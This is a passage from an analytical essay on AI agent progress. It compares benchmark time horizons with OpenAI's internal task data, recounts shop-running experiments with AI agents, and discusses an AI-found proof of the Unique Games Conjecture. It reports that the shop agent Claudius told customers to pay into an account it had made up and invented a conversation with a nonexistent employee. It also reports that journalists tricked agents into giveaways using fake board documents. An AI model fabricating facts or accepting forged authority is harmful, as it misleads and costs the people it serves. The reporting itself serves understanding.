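| October | 46% | 35% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

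The 80% horizons come from extending the curves to tasks far shorter than those in the data, so they are very approximate. Still, 16 minutes is close to Naam's estimate, and the slow growth agrees with his observation that OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly than forecasts imply. The 50% horizon grew faster. It rose 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months on METR's tasks, with an interval that reaches 4.9 months. Much of Naam's case for slow progress therefore depends on using the 80% horizon instead of the 50% one.

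Naam replies to three objections, one of which is that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) may not be the ideal measure. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and Naam used it to predict METR horizons that METR had not measured directly. A calculation without the index gives a similar answer. If the 63-minute 80% horizon that METR first measured for Claude Opus 4.6 in February doubled every 3.6 months, the best models would have reached about five hours by October, roughly 25 times Naam's figure for OpenAI. With METR's interval for the doubling time, the ratio could be from about 16 to 70. This calculation compares models from different companies, but it suggests that the gap doesn't come from the index.

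Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, which could make Naam's conclusions about the best AI systems too pessimistic. Such a lead wouldn't change the ratios of 33 and 41, since each compares a company's own models with its own work. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* cites an earlier graph by Naam in which Anthropic's Mythos model was not far off the ECI trend, which is some evidence against a very large lead.

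Anthropic's internal figures are inconclusive. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so the figure has no direct equivalent at OpenAI. METR found that Anthropic was improving on clearly defined benchmark tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative.

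The most serious objection is that some of OpenAI's tasks may be impossible. METR measures a task's length by how long people take to complete it, so most of its tasks are known to be possible. But a researcher may unknowingly ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or reach a speed the hardware can't achieve. If a fixed share of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the October figures would imply these horizons for the rest.

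| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 15% | 3.5 hours | 34 minutes |
| 30% | 5.7 hours | 78 minutes |

Impossible tasks distort the 80% horizon most, because an agent can't reach 80% at any length if more than a fifth of its tasks are impossible. But even if 30% of tasks were impossible, that would explain only about a fivefold difference. Impossible tasks also can't explain every gap between benchmarks and practice. In a study of real issues from software projects, METR (2025) was confident that agents could solve the tasks without extra context, yet people's overall judgement of the work was still much less favourable than the automatic test results. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that none of the models in METR's original paper succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of its tasks.

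The two kinds of horizon may also measure human time differently. METR times people who are new to a project. In its 2025 paper, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix a few issues in METR's own code. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who already knows the project, a benchmark horizon of 6.6 hours would correspond to between 22 and 79 minutes of that researcher's time. This difference in familiarity, together with a moderate share of impossible tasks, could explain the whole gap.

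Naam is therefore right that a benchmark horizon of several hours doesn't mean an agent can reliably take over several hours of somebody's job. The ratios are much weaker evidence that agents lack the skill to do such work. OpenAI could test this by giving its researchers a random sample of the tasks that agents failed, with the same instructions.

### Agents that run shops

Most steps in running a shop are easy, but the manager has to keep track of many of them and deal with whoever comes in. In Project Vend (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose products, set prices and talked to customers on the office messaging system. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves and did other physical work.

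Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but the shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost and charged $3 for a drink that employees could get free from a nearby fridge. It also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

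Claudius also gave discounts to almost anyone who argued for one, and offered Anthropic employees 25% off when they made up nearly all its customers. After an employee pointed this out, it announced a plan to end the discounts, then brought them back within days. Anthropic suspected that the model's training to be helpful made it agree to requests too readily. Claudius may have kept track of its goal of making a profit throughout and still given in to customers, although its behavior looks like a lost goal.

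In one episode, Claudius broke down more completely. It invented a conversation with a non-existent Andon Labs employee, then told customers that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blazer and tie. When people reminded it that it had no body, it tried to contact the building's security staff. It eventually returned to normal after wrongly deciding that the episode had been an April Fool's joke. This happened because a false belief had entered its record of events and its later messages built on that belief, not because it lacked business skill.

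In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models ran the shop with better tools, including a record of what each item had cost. Anthropic also made the agent check prices and delivery times before it promised anything. Weeks with a loss mostly disappeared. Poor bookkeeping had probably caused much of the pricing problem, since records and a checklist fixed so much of it, but the models also changed, so the size of each effect is uncertain.

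Giving Claudius a manager helped less. A second agent, nicknamed Seymour Cash, was supposed to enforce financial discipline, but it approved customers' requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on similar models, so they probably had the same weakness. Claudius also nearly agreed to buy onions months ahead at a fixed price, until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures.

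*The Wall Street Journal* tried a version of the shop in its newsroom in late 2025, with journalists as customers trying to outwit the agent that ran it. They persuaded the agent to make everything free, and it ordered a games console and a live fish. When a second agent, acting as its manager, tried to stop the giveaways, a reporter produced fake board documents stripping the manager of its authority, and the agents accepted them. The shop ended more than $1,000 in debt.

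A checklist can prevent this kind of failure only if its author anticipated the trick. The agents needed to judge whether a document was plausible and what the other person stood to gain. Simulations such as Vending-Bench include dishonest suppliers, but a program or another model plays them, whereas the journalists could keep inventing new approaches until one worked. The journalists also tried much harder to fool the agents than ordinary customers would, so their shop is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

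These shops used models from 2025, and newer ones are much better at staying on task. The programmer Armin Ronacher calls GPT-6 Astra "relentless in its pursuit of completion", but he still doesn't know how to work with it on actual software engineering. An agent this persistent can be hard to work with if its criteria for finishing a task differ from its user's.

### Proofs of open problems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of new mathematical results from an internal model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which had been a central open problem in the theory of computation since 2002.

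The conjecture concerns a kind of colouring puzzle in which links join many points and each point must receive one of k colours. Every link has a rule that determines the colour at one end from the colour at the other. If some colouring satisfies every rule, it is easy to find. A program can guess the colour of one point, follow the rules to the others, and start again with a different colour if it reaches a contradiction. In a connected puzzle, it needs at most k guesses.

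This method fails when even the best colouring breaks 1% of the rules. A single misleading rule gives the next point the wrong colour, and every point reached through it may then be wrong too, just as errors compound in a long task. Subhash Khot conjectured that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard even to tell puzzles where nearly all the rules can be obeyed from those where hardly any can. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

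The proof has consequences for many practical problems. One is dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A method from the 1990s always gets at least about 87.8% of the best possible number of links, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing any higher percentage is NP-hard.

Before the model started, Khot had chosen the question and stated it exactly, and other mathematicians had worked out why it mattered and proved partial results, including a closely related theorem in 2018. The model found the complete argument, which specialists had failed to find for over 20 years. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction, as Scott Aaronson reported in his blog post *The Mathocalypse*. The model therefore had to find useful intermediate goals beyond those experts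 had already found, not just carry out a known plan.

OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every inference. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches Khot's conjecture, but the statement is far shorter than the proof. Such a checker can also test each lemma separately, so a system with access to one can find a mistake long before it finishes the whole argument. A research team at OpenAI has no equivalent way to check whether it chose the right project.

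OpenAI provided formal versions of many of the proofs in the release, but not all. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and that it revised 14 others. A proof checker would have rejected the faulty step, so the withdrawn arguments presumably had no complete formal version.

Selection affects these proofs differently from OpenAI's delegated tasks. A checked proof is correct no matter how many failures came before it, so one is enough to show that a system can solve an extremely hard problem. But companies mostly publish their successes, so the published proofs don't show how often a system succeeds. A list of 20 proofs would look the same whether the system had tried 20 open problems or 1,000.
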